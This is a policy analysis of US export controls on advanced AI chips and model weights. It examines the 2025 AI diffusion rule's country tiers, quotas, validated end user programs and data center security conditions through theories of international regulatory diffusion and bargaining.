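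Bank capital rules were easy to spread abroad. After the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England agreed on a common way to measure how much capital banks should hold against their risks. Central bankers from the G-10, a group of large industrial economies, adopted guidelines in December 1987. By some accounts, Japan, Germany and France went along because they feared that their banks would otherwise fall short of the standards in New York and London. Many developing countries then adopted the same 8 percent minimum, though nothing obliged them to. Banks from countries without the rule looked risky, which gave their governments good reason to adopt it, so Washington could mostly rely on market pressure.

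Chip controls increase the rewards for defying them, as economic sanctions do in Simmons's example. The harder it is for a Chinese company to buy H100s, the more it will pay to buy them from a reseller, or rent them from a data center, in a country that does not enforce the ban. The harm to Washington is also large, since diverted chips defeat the purpose of the controls. In such cases, Simmons expects the leader to apply political pressure and to devote resources to this up to the size of the harm.

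The kind of pressure the leader uses depends on where the harm comes from. If it comes from a few known places, the leader can deal with each separately. If the business can easily move, closing it down in one country makes it more profitable in the next, so Simmons expects the leader to set up a broad international institution that can gather information, pressure countries that do not comply and coordinate punishment.

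BIS responded to this problem of moving targets by widening its controls from China to the whole world, but Washington did not create the institution. One likely reason is that the bank rules needed foreign regulators to write and enforce them, whereas BIS could act directly on Nvidia and TSMC without persuading anyone. Acting alone also left BIS without the shared inspections and reporting that Simmons thought would be needed, and a supplier in Taiwan can do little about a server that disappears from a warehouse in Jakarta.

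Simmons expected the dominant country to consult little, because its decisions change everyone else's options so drastically that "any negotiations that follow are merely splitting hairs." On this view, later talks over chips would cover only details such as quotas and paperwork, because buyers would already have lost their earlier freedom to buy.

### Hubs and rival powers

The illustration assumed a value for b. In the real world, b depends on who else can supply the chips. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why a few states can end up with so much control. Global networks tend to grow unevenly, so much of the traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect").

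To use a hub on its territory against other countries, a state needs domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with financial messaging, which banks use to arrange transfers. If the United States and its allies agree, they can use financial messaging both to monitor other countries and to cut them off. On the internet, the United States can collect information without its allies' consent, but it has no domestic institution that would let it cut other countries out.

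Washington can use chips as a chokepoint because US export law covers both Nvidia and TSMC. The chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the supply chain for nuclear goods. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the international regime for nuclear exports.

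Washington can monitor chips much less closely than bank transfers, because a bank sends a message through the network for every transfer, while a data center can run a chip for years without reporting to anyone in America. License applications do provide some information. SIPRI observes that China's controls on critical minerals have given Beijing a far more detailed picture of which foreign companies depend on its products, and American applications presumably do the same for BIS. To learn what happens after a sale, Washington has to make reporting a condition of the license. Farrell and Newman's reasoning also suggests that Washington would rather have foreigners rent computing power from American cloud companies than own chips, since a cloud company knows its customers and can cut them off at any time. BIS's decision in November 2026 to exempt American companies from its new license requirement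 in countries such as Indonesia is consistent with that preference.

Chokepoints do not last forever, and other countries have them too. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* (2026) that controlling one requires a near monopoly, not just a market lead. Fishman puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 85 percent and China's share of rare earth refining at roughly 90 percent. (Nvidia's share of computing capacity is lower, but most of the rest belongs to Google and Amazon, which are also American.) Farrell and Newman wrote in their 2025 essay *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States was discovering what it is like to have others use these methods against it. If China stops rare earth shipments, Washington may have to give up some of its controls to get the shipments resumed.

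Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, gives more weight to agreement among the strongest states. His book *All Politics Is Global* (2007), which he summarized in Cato Unbound the same year, argues that governments with large home markets, at the time the United States and the European Union, write the rules that others follow. Global regulation works when these powers agree; otherwise each promotes its own standard and the other countries divide between them. Drezner's example is genetically modified crops. American and European rules differed, neither side persuaded the other, and the rest of the world split.

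In Drezner's theory, smaller states can block action in a universal organization such as the United Nations, but this has little effect because the great powers can act elsewhere. The United States and Europe had a private body, ICANN, manage the internet when a UN agency, the International Telecommunication Union, stood in the way of their plans. Washington's move from Wassenaar to its own regulations looks much the same. Drezner says great powers also use unilateral measures with effects abroad, but he expects these to create regional spheres of influence and thinks a worldwide regime requires agreement among the great powers.

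Drezner's theory therefore implies a smaller role for unilateral chip controls than Gruber's does. The controls would bind countries that depend mainly on American suppliers, and China would compete for the rest with its own package of chips and rules. The theory needs some adjustment, because Drezner measures power by the size of the market a state regulates, which matters to sellers who want to enter it, while chip controls act on buyers and depend for their power on the lack of another good seller. If Huawei could supply good chips in quantity, b would rise everywhere, and the predictions of Drezner and Gruber would become much harder to tell apart, because Gruber's powerful state can act alone only as long as exclusion hurts other countries.

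### The leader's own costs

When a country refuses the conditions, an American company loses the sale. Suppose Washington's conditions impose a burden of 5 on every country. The country with b = 2 buys, and the country with b = 7 goes to a competitor. The US government may think the added security is worth the lost sale, but Nvidia bears the loss, and its competitor gains revenue, customers and experience. Harsh terms today can therefore weaken Washington's position later, because the competitor can use those gains to improve the alternative. If b rises from 2 to 7, the most Washington can demand falls from 8 to 3.

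Supporters of the controls have a reasonable answer while chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, it loses little when one buyer refuses, because another is waiting. The objection gets stronger as supply catches up with demand, or if the countries that refuse are large enough to support a competitor on their own.

The companies that bear the cost also have influence at home. Drezner writes that the more domestic interests have invested in existing arrangements, the harder it is for a government to change them, and that industries that cannot easily leave a business put more effort into politics. Simmons assumes that a dominant regulator has already settled what it wants, and that no reaction abroad will make it reverse its rule. That assumption was plausible for American bank regulation, which mainly served a huge home market, but it does not fit the AI diffusion rule, which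 dealt with foreign sales. Nvidia fought that rule at home, and Washington abandoned it after four months.

A government that can drop its rules quickly can also tighten them quickly, and that risk makes American chips worth less to buyers. Suppose the country in the illustration thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Washington will cut it off, and that its chips would then be worth nothing. American chips are now worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 to it, and the most it will accept in conditions is 7 − b. If b is 7, it will accept no conditions.

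The most the leader can demand in each case is:

| | No risk of being cut off | 30% risk of being cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Poor alternative (b = 2) | 8 | 5 |
| Good alternative (b = 7) | 3 | 0 |

A leader's bargaining power depends on both the alternatives to its product and its own reliability, so it can lose that power by being unpredictable even if its product is excellent. The assumption that a country gets nothing after being cut off is harsh. If a country with a good alternative could switch to it immediately, American chips would be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1 to it, and it would accept conditions that reduced that value by up to 2.1. Chips that a country already owns also keep working after a ban on new sales, whereas rented computing power can stop the same day. A country worried that Washington might cut it off therefore has a reason to own its chips and to keep a second supplier,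 even a worse one.

Buyers have some grounds for worry. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a June 2026 order in which the Commerce Department required Anthropic, an American AI company, to obtain licenses before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, which showed that an alliance offers little protection. The order covered AI models, not chips, but it came from the department that licenses chip exports.

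Washington may also change the rules for reasons unrelated to the buyer. SIPRI reports that the Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. An Indonesian company could meet every condition and still lose its chip supply because of a dispute over rare earths. It could also spend heavily on security before Washington drops the requirement for its less careful competitors. If it expects that, it will delay the spending.

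This is probably the best argument for negotiating. In the table, a country that is sure of its supply will accept conditions costing 3 more than a country that fears a cutoff will accept, whichever alternative it has. A leader that could credibly promise supply would gain that much bargaining power by giving up some of its freedom to change its policy. Unilateral rules cannot easily provide such a promise, since BIS can rewrite them without asking anyone.

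A negotiated agreement would make a reversal harder, but not impossible. In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement that it and other powers had negotiated with Iran, and restored sanctions that also applied to foreign companies. Its European allies protested, and France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet", as Farrell and Newman recount. A country negotiating over chips would consider that withdrawal when deciding how far to trust an American commitment.

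## What did the AI diffusion rule require of each group of countries?

The AI diffusion rule required a license to send an advanced AI chip to any country in the world, but eased that requirement by different amounts for three groups of countries, which commentators call Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3. It was Washington's most ambitious attempt to publish its terms instead of negotiating them, although it left other governments a little room to negotiate. Exporters never had to follow these terms, because BIS gave up enforcing the rule two days before the compliance date of May 15, 2025.

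The worldwide requirement covered data center chips above BIS's existing performance thresholds. Powerful gaming cards could still go to most countries without a license.

### Tier 1: near-free access for 18 allies

Tier 1 consisted of Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose places where the government had measures against the diversion of advanced technology and where local conditions encouraged firms to use AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

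The list split the European Union. Ten members were on it and 17 were not, among them Poland, Portugal, Austria and Greece.

Chip sales to the 18 Tier 1 countries were nearly unrestricted, though the White House said in its summary of the rule that "no restrictions" applied. A buyer there could use a license exception after signing a one-time certificate. In it, the buyer promised not to pass the chips to a company outside Tier 1 without permission from BIS, and not to rent such a company enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only when the buyer's chips reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

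The exception also depended on who owned the buyer. A data center in Germany with a Polish parent company could not use it. A German company needed BIS authorization to resell its H100s to a Polish customer, although goods normally move between the two countries without export formalities because both are in the EU's single market.

### Tier 2: a ceiling for each country

Most of the world fell into Tier 2. BIS would presume approval of license applications until the chips licensed to a country from 2025 to 2027 totaled 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. It would deny applications beyond that cap. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke down or left the country freed up room under the cap. BIS planned to publish a running total for each country.

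Every application needed a purchase order or similar contract for a stated quantity, and a license generally lasted one year instead of the usual four. These rules made it harder for companies to reserve part of the national allocation for chips they might never buy. BIS did not divide the allocation among buyers, so it was in effect first come, first served.

Every Tier 2 country also had the same ceiling, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, was allowed as much as Iceland, with about 400,000.

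A government could double its country's ceiling by giving Washington security assurances about the chips. The White House described broader agreements that would align a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. BIS listed no countries with such an agreement when it published the rule. A company that wanted to exceed the ceiling was supposed to provide contact details for officials in its own government so that BIS could approach them. This gave companies a reason to press their governments to negotiate.

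A company could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license if it certified that it had not already used up its allowance. These chips did not count against the national ceiling. The certificate was new paperwork for a Polish university, which could previously buy H100s without a license, but the exception eased the rules for a university in Kazakhstan, which had needed a license for even one.

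BIS also exempted chips passing through factories, so that the rule would not disrupt supply chains. A private company in Malaysia could receive chips to build into servers without using up Malaysia's allocation, provided the servers were not going to an arms-embargoed country. The company could not use those chips to train a model.

### Tier 3: the arms-embargoed countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept its presumption of denial for Country Group D:5, Macau, and companies based there. A Chinese-owned data center in France, for example, could not use France's privileges. In January 2026, BIS (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports of H200-class chips to China and Macau, so the presumption no longer applies uniformly.

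### Two routes for trusted companies

A company could avoid the national ceilings by becoming a validated end user (VEU). The diffusion rule divided this status into two types, based on where the company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters.

Companies from the United States or a Tier 1 country could apply to become Universal Validated End Users. This single authorization would let them build data centers almost anywhere outside Tier 3, but they could keep at most 25 percent of their computing power outside the United States and Tier 1, and at most 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. Only American companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

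Suppose an American cloud company owned the equivalent of a million H100s. It would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in Tier 2, but no more than 70,000 in any one Tier 2 country, so it would need at least four such countries to use its full allowance. If it put 70,000 in Malaysia, they would not count against Malaysia's ceiling of 50,000.

Companies from Tier 2 could apply to become National VEUs, which needed a separate authorization for each country in which they operated. Each had its own quota, which rose over time:

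| Period | Total allowed per company, per country (million TPP) | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

BIS set these quotas about 12 months behind its forecast of the clusters that developers would need to train the largest models. A National VEU could therefore become very large, but if the forecast was right, it would always be about a generation behind the frontier. National VEU chips did not count toward the country ceiling, and one country could have several such companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

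Both kinds of VEU had to accept American security standards, but BIS offered Universal VEUs more certainty. It would decide their complete applications within 30 days, "as appropriate", and promised to attach no conditions to the original approval beyond those it had published. It could add requirements for a National VEU depending on the country.

### Model weights

BIS had never before restricted the export of model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The diffusion rule added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS chose training computation as a rough measure of a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

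An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10,000 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 10 million seconds

or nearly four months, at full theoretical speed. Real training runs are slower. No model in existence had crossed the threshold when BIS published the rule, Winter-Levy wrote.

Model weights above the threshold needed a license for every destination, and BIS would presume denial for any company based outside the United States and Tier 1. Companies based in the United States or Tier 1 could use a license exception to store weights in any country outside Tier 3, if the facility met security standards. An American company could run its best model in its own data center in India and sell access to Indian customers, but it could not give the weights to an Indian company without a license. BIS also exempted permanent employees of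 American and Tier 1 companies from the license requirement, so the American company's Indian engineers could keep working on the model.

The control had its own foreign direct product rule, under which BIS treated the chips in a data center as major components of a plant and the model weights as the plant's product. If a French developer trained a model above the threshold in Paris on Nvidia chips, the weights would be subject to the EAR because of the chips, and the developer would need a license to give them to a partner in Brazil. Retraining the model later on Chinese chips would not end US jurisdiction over it.

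The rule exempted published weights, even for models above the threshold, as well as models built from published ones with a modest amount of further training. BIS reasoned that open models let small companies and independent researchers work on AI, and that the best of them were still weaker than the best closed ones. It also exempted any closed model that was no more capable than the best open one, since there was little reason to steal weights when better ones were free. Any developer, including a Chinese one, could therefore narrow the American control by publishing a model stronger than the best open one.

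BIS had argued that a single leak of advanced weights could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model's full abilities. That argument applies at least as well to weights that anyone can download, so the exemption for open-weight models is consistent with it only as long as those models stay well behind closed ones. BIS acknowledged this by promising to keep monitoring open models.

The weight control also had to cover a gap in the chip ceilings. BIS said its licensing policy would let Tier 2 buyers train any model short of the frontier. But if one company got a country's entire allocation of 50,000 H100s, it could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a little over three weeks at full speed, or about ten weeks at a third of that speed. BIS barred validated companies from training controlled models in Tier 2 without permission. It published no such ban for ordinary licensees, though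 it could write one into a license.

The rule also affected training inside the United States. If an American cloud provider trained a controlled model for the US subsidiary of an Indian group, for example, BIS told the provider to ask whether the customer planned to send the weights abroad. If the customer exported them without a license, the provider might have aided a violation.

### A Polish company that wants 100,000 H100s

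Suppose a cloud company with its headquarters in Warsaw wanted to install 100,000 H100s in Poland. The order comes to

100,000 × 15,800 = 1,580,000,000 TPP

which is exactly twice Poland's standard ceiling. The company had four routes to this much computing power, though it would not own the chips under the last of them:

| Route | Chips available | What the company must accept | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
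| Small orders | 1,700 a year | Signed certificate, direct delivery | The seller, who reports to BIS |
| Ordinary license | 50,000, or 100,000 after an agreement with Washington, less what other Polish buyers have taken | Firm purchase order, any license conditions | BIS, and both governments for the doubling |
| National VEU | 100,000 from October 2025 | Security standards, regular reports, limits on training | BIS and other US agencies, probably with Warsaw's cooperation |
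| Renting from a Universal VEU | Depends on the provider's size | No ownership, limits on training | The provider, within its limits |

Under the small-order exception, the company would need nearly 59 years. It could not speed this up by ordering through subsidiaries, because BIS counted all chips against the ultimate parent.

With an ordinary license, a Polish company that wanted 100,000 advanced chips could get half of them, if it applied before anyone else in Poland. It could get all of them only if the Polish government signed an agreement with the United States that doubled the country's allocation, and its order would then use up the whole allocation. No other Polish company could get a license for advanced chips until after 2027, or until some of the 100,000 wore out. The Polish government might well hesitate to ask for an agreement on those terms.

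National VEU status was therefore the realistic way to own the chips. The company's quota would have reached 1,582.5 million TPP in the fourth quarter of 2025, just enough for the order. It could have installed about 40,000 chips under the first quota and added more every quarter. It would have had to give BIS a list of its customers, report its chips twice a year and let American officials inspect its records.

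BIS was inconsistent about how much a company's approval as a National VEU would depend on the Polish government. In one part of the rule, assurances between the two governments "may be sought" before BIS approves a company. In the guidelines, an arrangement between them is a condition of eligibility, and the company may lose its status if either government ends the arrangement. On the stricter reading, a company that met every other standard could be refused because its government had not reached an agreement with the United States.

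The company could also rent. To place 100,000 H100s in Poland under the 7 percent limit, a provider would need

100,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1.43 million

Very few companies had close to the needed number of H100-equivalents worldwide in 2025, and the largest were American. The provider would own and run the data center and could not let the Polish company train a controlled model on it.

### Control, promotion and leverage

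Three conflicting aims help explain the rule's design. BIS wanted to control the spread of the most powerful systems. It also wanted to promote chip sales, because foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and because American developers would need data centers abroad to stay ahead. Finally, it wanted concessions in return for chips.

Winter-Levy traces much of this to the G42 negotiations. Officials considered the result a success, but they could not bargain for months over every company in the world. They wanted to turn the concessions they had won from G42 into standard conditions that any company could meet through one application. They also wanted American cloud companies to serve as gatekeepers in countries that officials did not fully trust.

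The rule used the ceilings and the 12-month lag for control, and the exceptions for Tier 1 and small orders for promotion. Its leverage came from the difference between what a company could get with and without validation. In 2027 one National VEU could hold 5,064 million TPP, more than six times as much as all the unvalidated license holders in its country combined. BIS said the national ceilings would encourage companies to seek validated status. In terms of the earlier illustration, BIS reduced what a country got for refusing, then offered most of the difference back to companies that accepted its conditions.

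The aims of promoting sales and keeping control conflicted most over American companies' own investments abroad. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" but did not want to "offshore this critical technology". The limits of 50, 25 and 7 percent are a compromise between letting companies such as Microsoft and Amazon build wherever customers wanted and keeping them at home. BIS published no calculation showing why it chose 7 percent rather than 5 or 15.

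Leverage also depends on buyers having no other supplier. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes the framework as an attempt to use the current leading role of American and some allied companies. Opponents in industry argued that the hurdles would push Tier 2 countries toward Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, which is called backfill. Officials replied that China could not export many AI chips. Huawei did not seem to have equipped any data center abroad with its own advanced chips, and China was still smuggling and stockpiling foreign ones for its own use. That was a strong reply in January 2025, but it justified high demands only while China's chip shortage lasted, and the resentment the rule would cause could last longer.

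### Weak points in the design

The choice of Tier 1 countries was hard to defend case by case. It left out 19 of NATO's 32 members, as well as India, which Winter-Levy calls a key Asian partner. BIS published its two criteria but no findings about individual countries, so Portugal, for example, could not learn which criterion it had failed. Winter-Levy's point that the rule would mainly affect a few countries is a good answer to concerns about computing power, but it does little to answer an ally's objection to being under the same ceiling as Saudi Arabia.

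BIS also published no procedure for a country to apply for Tier 1 and no standard that would guarantee entry, though a government could double its ceiling and a company could become a National VEU. BIS could add a country to Tier 1 at any time, and it planned to review allocations every year with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. This gave Washington flexibility but somewhat weakened its leverage, because a government would have a much stronger reason to pass particular laws if it knew they would earn it a place in Tier 1.

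The country ceiling stayed at 790 million TPP between early 2025 and 2027. Over the same period, BIS raised the National VEU quota eightfold, and it expected leading developers to keep increasing their computing power several times over each year. Because the ceiling was set in TPP, about 12,500 chips four times as powerful as the H100 would exhaust it. BIS could argue that a ceiling that fell behind would push serious buyers to seek validation, as it wanted. Smaller countries without a company able to pass the review would get less.

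The 7 percent limit favored the biggest cloud companies. A provider with a million H100-equivalents could put 70,000 in one Tier 2 country, while one with 10,000 could put only 700 there. Read literally, the limit would leave a small validated provider worse off than an unvalidated company, which could import about 1,700 a year under the small-order exception. A provider would need more than 24,000 chips worldwide for 7 percent to exceed that. The limit's purpose was to stop a company from concentrating its best equipment in one country whose government might seize it or grow closer to China. The White House estimated that 7 percent would likely amount to hundreds of thousands of chips, but that would be true only for the very largest providers, those with several million.

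Smugglers could try to exploit the small-order exception with shell companies. If thirty shells each bought their yearly limit, they could import about 51,000 H100s without a license, slightly more than a country's ceiling. BIS anticipated part of this problem, so it counted orders by ultimate parent, required direct delivery to the buyer without distributors, and excluded resale within the country. Exporters had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, and send it the buyer's certificate within 30 days of every shipment.

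These precautions work against a company that discloses its owners. But a smuggler would register the shell companies under unrelated names, and each could truthfully certify that it had received no chips before. BIS might notice thirty new companies at similar addresses when the certificates arrived, but by then the chips could be in another country. Still, before the rule, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia could buy any number of H100s without a license or a certificate, so even an exception that smugglers could exploit would have given BIS records it lacked.

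## What security conditions did data centers abroad have to meet?

To become a validated end user, a data center company had to accept American rules on its buildings, staff, suppliers and customers. These conditions resembled ordinary regulation more than any other part of the AI diffusion rule did. BIS had tried looser conditions a few months earlier.

### The program of autumn 2024

BIS already ran a VEU program for companies in China and India. In October 2024 it opened the program to data centers in any country where exports of advanced chips needed a license, except those under arms embargoes.

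Under the rule published in the Federal Register (2024), an applicant had to submit a cybersecurity plan, an account of how much computing power each use needed, and the names of current and potential customers, unless the law forbade disclosing them. The applicant also had to let US officials inspect the site, and its government had to give the US government assurances about the technology. BIS would then tailor conditions to each case. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy had to approve an applicant unanimously but could remove one by majority vote.

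BIS expected ten applications to its Validated End User program for data centers. In *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), it promised to name every approved data center in the EAR, but the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) noted that none were listed at the launch. BIS does not appear to have named one since, under either version of the program. It had little time to, since the diffusion rule replaced the first version after three and a half months and BIS gave up enforcing the second four months later.

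### Cybersecurity

The diffusion rule turned the tailored conditions into a standard list of 19 paragraphs, which BIS published as Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR. The Warsaw company that wanted 100,000 H100s, for example, would have had to meet these conditions to become a National VEU.

The data centers would have had to follow NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, at a level consistent with FedRAMP High. This is the strictest level of the program through which the US government approves cloud services for its own use. BIS added nine controls, including guards at the entrances around the clock and testers who try to get past the building's defenses. Every year, an assessor accredited by FedRAMP would have had to certify compliance. Most such assessors are American companies.

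The company also had to adopt all the best practices in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an advisory information sheet from the US National Security Agency. It had to keep records of how customers used its systems.

For the weights of the most advanced closed models, BIS went further. A company had to store them on devices that no other organization used, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection that reached them. Extra restrictions applied if a thief could extract the weights through that connection in six months or less. For a model whose weights take up 2 terabytes, that works out at

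2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

or about 40 pages of plain text a second. A popular chatbot sends out more than that, so the company could offer it only through a narrow, well-defined interface that it had secured against attempts to copy the model.

### Buildings and staff

BIS allowed no windows in the areas that housed the servers. A site needed either a roving guard patrol at all hours or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response time. It also had to meet three sections of a US Defense Department building standard for rooms where people handle classified intelligence.

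The company needed procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips". BIS did not specify who might seize them, but the host government is the obvious candidate. The Warsaw company would therefore have had to plan to prevent seizure by its own government, and it probably also needed assurances from that government.

The company had to keep a chain of custody for chips in transit and report within 30 days if any were stolen, lost or tampered with. BIS relied on paperwork and guards here rather than on location tracking built into the chips.

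Anyone with unescorted access to the data center had to pass a background check. BIS told companies to deny this access to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country, or for a company on the Entity List. People who had worked for other companies from those countries needed extra vetting. BIS set no time limit on past employment, so an engineer who had served in the Russian army 30 years earlier and then become a Polish citizen would seemingly have needed an escort. The check was based on employment rather than nationality, so a Chinese engineer with no such history could pass.

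BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026 to comply with paragraph 14 (baseline security, including the building rules), paragraph 15 (cybersecurity for AI) and paragraph 18 (staff vetting). The other conditions would have applied from May 15, 2025.

### Suppliers, investors and partners

A validated company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. It also had to stop depending on products and services that the US Federal Communications Commission lists as security threats, such as Huawei's telecoms equipment. The US government had won a similar concession from G42 in private talks.

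These conditions covered the company's parents and subsidiaries as well as its data centers. None of these firms could have ties to Chinese military end users, including research agreements. They also had to obey US limits on investing in Chinese chip, quantum computing and AI companies as if they were American. The company had to tell BIS about joint ventures with Chinese firms and about nearly all Chinese shareholdings and loans. If the Warsaw company belonged to a Polish conglomerate, it would have had to report a sister firm that made washing machines with a Chinese partner.

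### Who may rent the computing power

The conditions on customers let BIS regulate the rental of computing power, which the rest of the export rules did not clearly cover. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS had taken the position since January 2009 that such rentals were not subject to the EAR. Validated data centers accepted limits on them in exchange for chips.

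A validated company needed BIS's permission to train a controlled model in Tier 2 or for a customer from there, but it could adapt a controlled model without permission if the adaptation took no more than 25 percent of the original training operations. It had to check its customers continually and prevent Chinese military and intelligence bodies from using its machines.

Other Chinese customers faced fewer restrictions. BIS did not prohibit renting out computing power to run finished models, and said it would prohibit this only if it placed equivalent limits on computing power in the United States. The training limit also did not cover models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By outside estimates, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with only a few percent of that number.

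BIS also made the company responsible for ensuring that nobody used its chips for human rights abuses or the repression of democracy, and listed censorship, unlawful surveillance and abusive genetic data collection as examples. An applicant needed a credible plan for respecting human rights, or a record of doing so. This was an unusually broad duty for a chip sale, but BIS did not provide an assessor or a test for it, as it had for cybersecurity. A cloud company often cannot see what its customers compute. If its own government ordered such surveillance, the company would have to choose between obeying local law and keeping its chip supply.

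### Reports, inspections and the penalty

Every February and August, the company had to send BIS a count of its advanced chips at each facility, including those that had broken, moved or gone missing. It had to keep records for five years and cooperate when BIS audited its records and buildings. A Universal VEU also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new country.

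A company that broke the conditions could lose its status "on a national or global basis", along with future chip allocations and licenses. The global penalty would have made large cloud companies strict about which customers they accepted. If an American provider served a barred customer in Malaysia, it could lose its privileges in Brazil and India too. A small customer with a complicated ownership structure might bring in very little revenue, so the provider would have good reason to turn it away, even if BIS would have allowed the sale. Banks reacted similarly after governments fined them over money laundering, closing accounts for whole categories of customers. BIS offered no appeal to customers that providers rejected.

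When several companies shared a site, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted the chips' owner to apply. If the owner could not vouch for everything, it had to name the others involved, such as the landlord or the security contractor, and might need written assurances from them.

A company could also lose its status without breaking any condition. In 2025, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* removed chip plants of the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix, and a plant listed under Intel's name, from the older VEU program. BIS removed them because it had changed its policy on supplying foreign-owned factories in China.

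### What US law asked at home

A company in Texas could buy 100,000 H100s in January 2025 without meeting any of these conditions. The contrast with a validated data center abroad was wide:

| | Validated data center abroad | Data center in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Security standard | FedRAMP High and nine more controls, with yearly certification | FedRAMP only for cloud services that federal agencies use |
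| Staff | Background checks and exclusions | No general vetting rule, though some foreign employees needed a license to see controlled technology |
| Customers | Continual checks, limits on training | No general duty to check who rents; the Commerce Department had proposed checks on foreign customers |
| Reports | Chip count twice a year | None in force; BIS had proposed reports on very large clusters |
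| Inspection | Audits by US officials | No general program |

BIS had a good reason to demand more chip accounting abroad than at home, but a much weaker one to demand more cybersecurity. If someone steals servers in Texas, American police can look for them, and exporting them to China is a crime under American law. The US government has no such powers in Malaysia, so it needed data center companies to promise to count their chips and admit inspectors. But hackers can steal model weights over the internet from Texas as easily as from Malaysia, and the American developers whose weights were most worth stealing kept them largely in the United States.

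### The supercomputer precedent

Foreign buyers had accepted American supervision of computers before. In 1987 Washington agreed to sell India a Cray supercomputer for forecasting the monsoon. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and American officials feared that it would also use the machine for weapons design or codebreaking. India had asked for a two-processor model but got a slower single-processor one. It also accepted limits on who could use the machine and for what, and allowed American staff on site to monitor compliance.

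By the 1990s, US export regulations had a standard list of safeguards for such sales. Security staff at the site could hold the passwords, inspect programs and stop a run in progress. The exporter's representatives guided them, so sellers already helped control access.

The precedent shows that a nonaligned government would accept close supervision to get a machine it badly wanted. The approach also had a drawback, because India set up its own supercomputer program in 1988 and unveiled its first machine, the PARAM, in 1991. Supervision was also much easier then, since American staff could watch one Cray in one room, whereas the Warsaw company would have had 100,000 chips serving perhaps thousands of customers. The United States also worked with Japan, the other main producer of supercomputers, and the two agreed on common safeguards in 1991.

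### Did the risks justify the conditions?

BIS wanted to prevent the theft of model weights, the diversion of chips, and the remote use of chips by barred companies. The conditions addressed some of these risks better than others.

The risk of theft was a good reason for strict security at an American cloud company's sites abroad, which could hold the weights of the best models. The Warsaw company would also have had to remove its windows and pay for a yearly assessment, but theft was a poor reason for this because a company based outside Tier 1 could not have kept controlled weights in its own building. BIS could answer that less advanced models are worth stealing too, and that a secure building also protects the chips.

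The chip counts and inspections would have made it hard for a validated company to hide diversion, but a smuggler would not have applied for validation. Validation would have helped indirectly, by letting BIS spend less time on companies it had already checked and more on the rest.

The customer checks probably had the best justification, since a Chinese firm that can rent chips in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle them. Their weakness was that they still allowed too much. BIS has since dropped the framework but kept the idea of checking customers. In January 2026 it required Chinese buyers of H200-class chips to screen their own remote users, and in November 2026 it required licenses for large rentals to Chinese companies.

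Cost was an obvious objection to these conditions. BIS filed the 2024 applications under an existing paperwork estimate of 29.4 minutes each, which is hard to believe for an application with a cybersecurity plan and a full customer list. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, complained that the diffusion rule as a whole applied "regardless of use case or cluster size". The same was true of the security standard, since a validated data center needed the same protection whether it forecast the weather or held a frontier model. BIS could reply that nobody had to seek validation, and that a company buying 100,000 H100s, at tens of thousands of dollars each, could afford guards. This is convincing for the largest buyers, but a smaller company would have spread the same fixed costs over far fewer chips.

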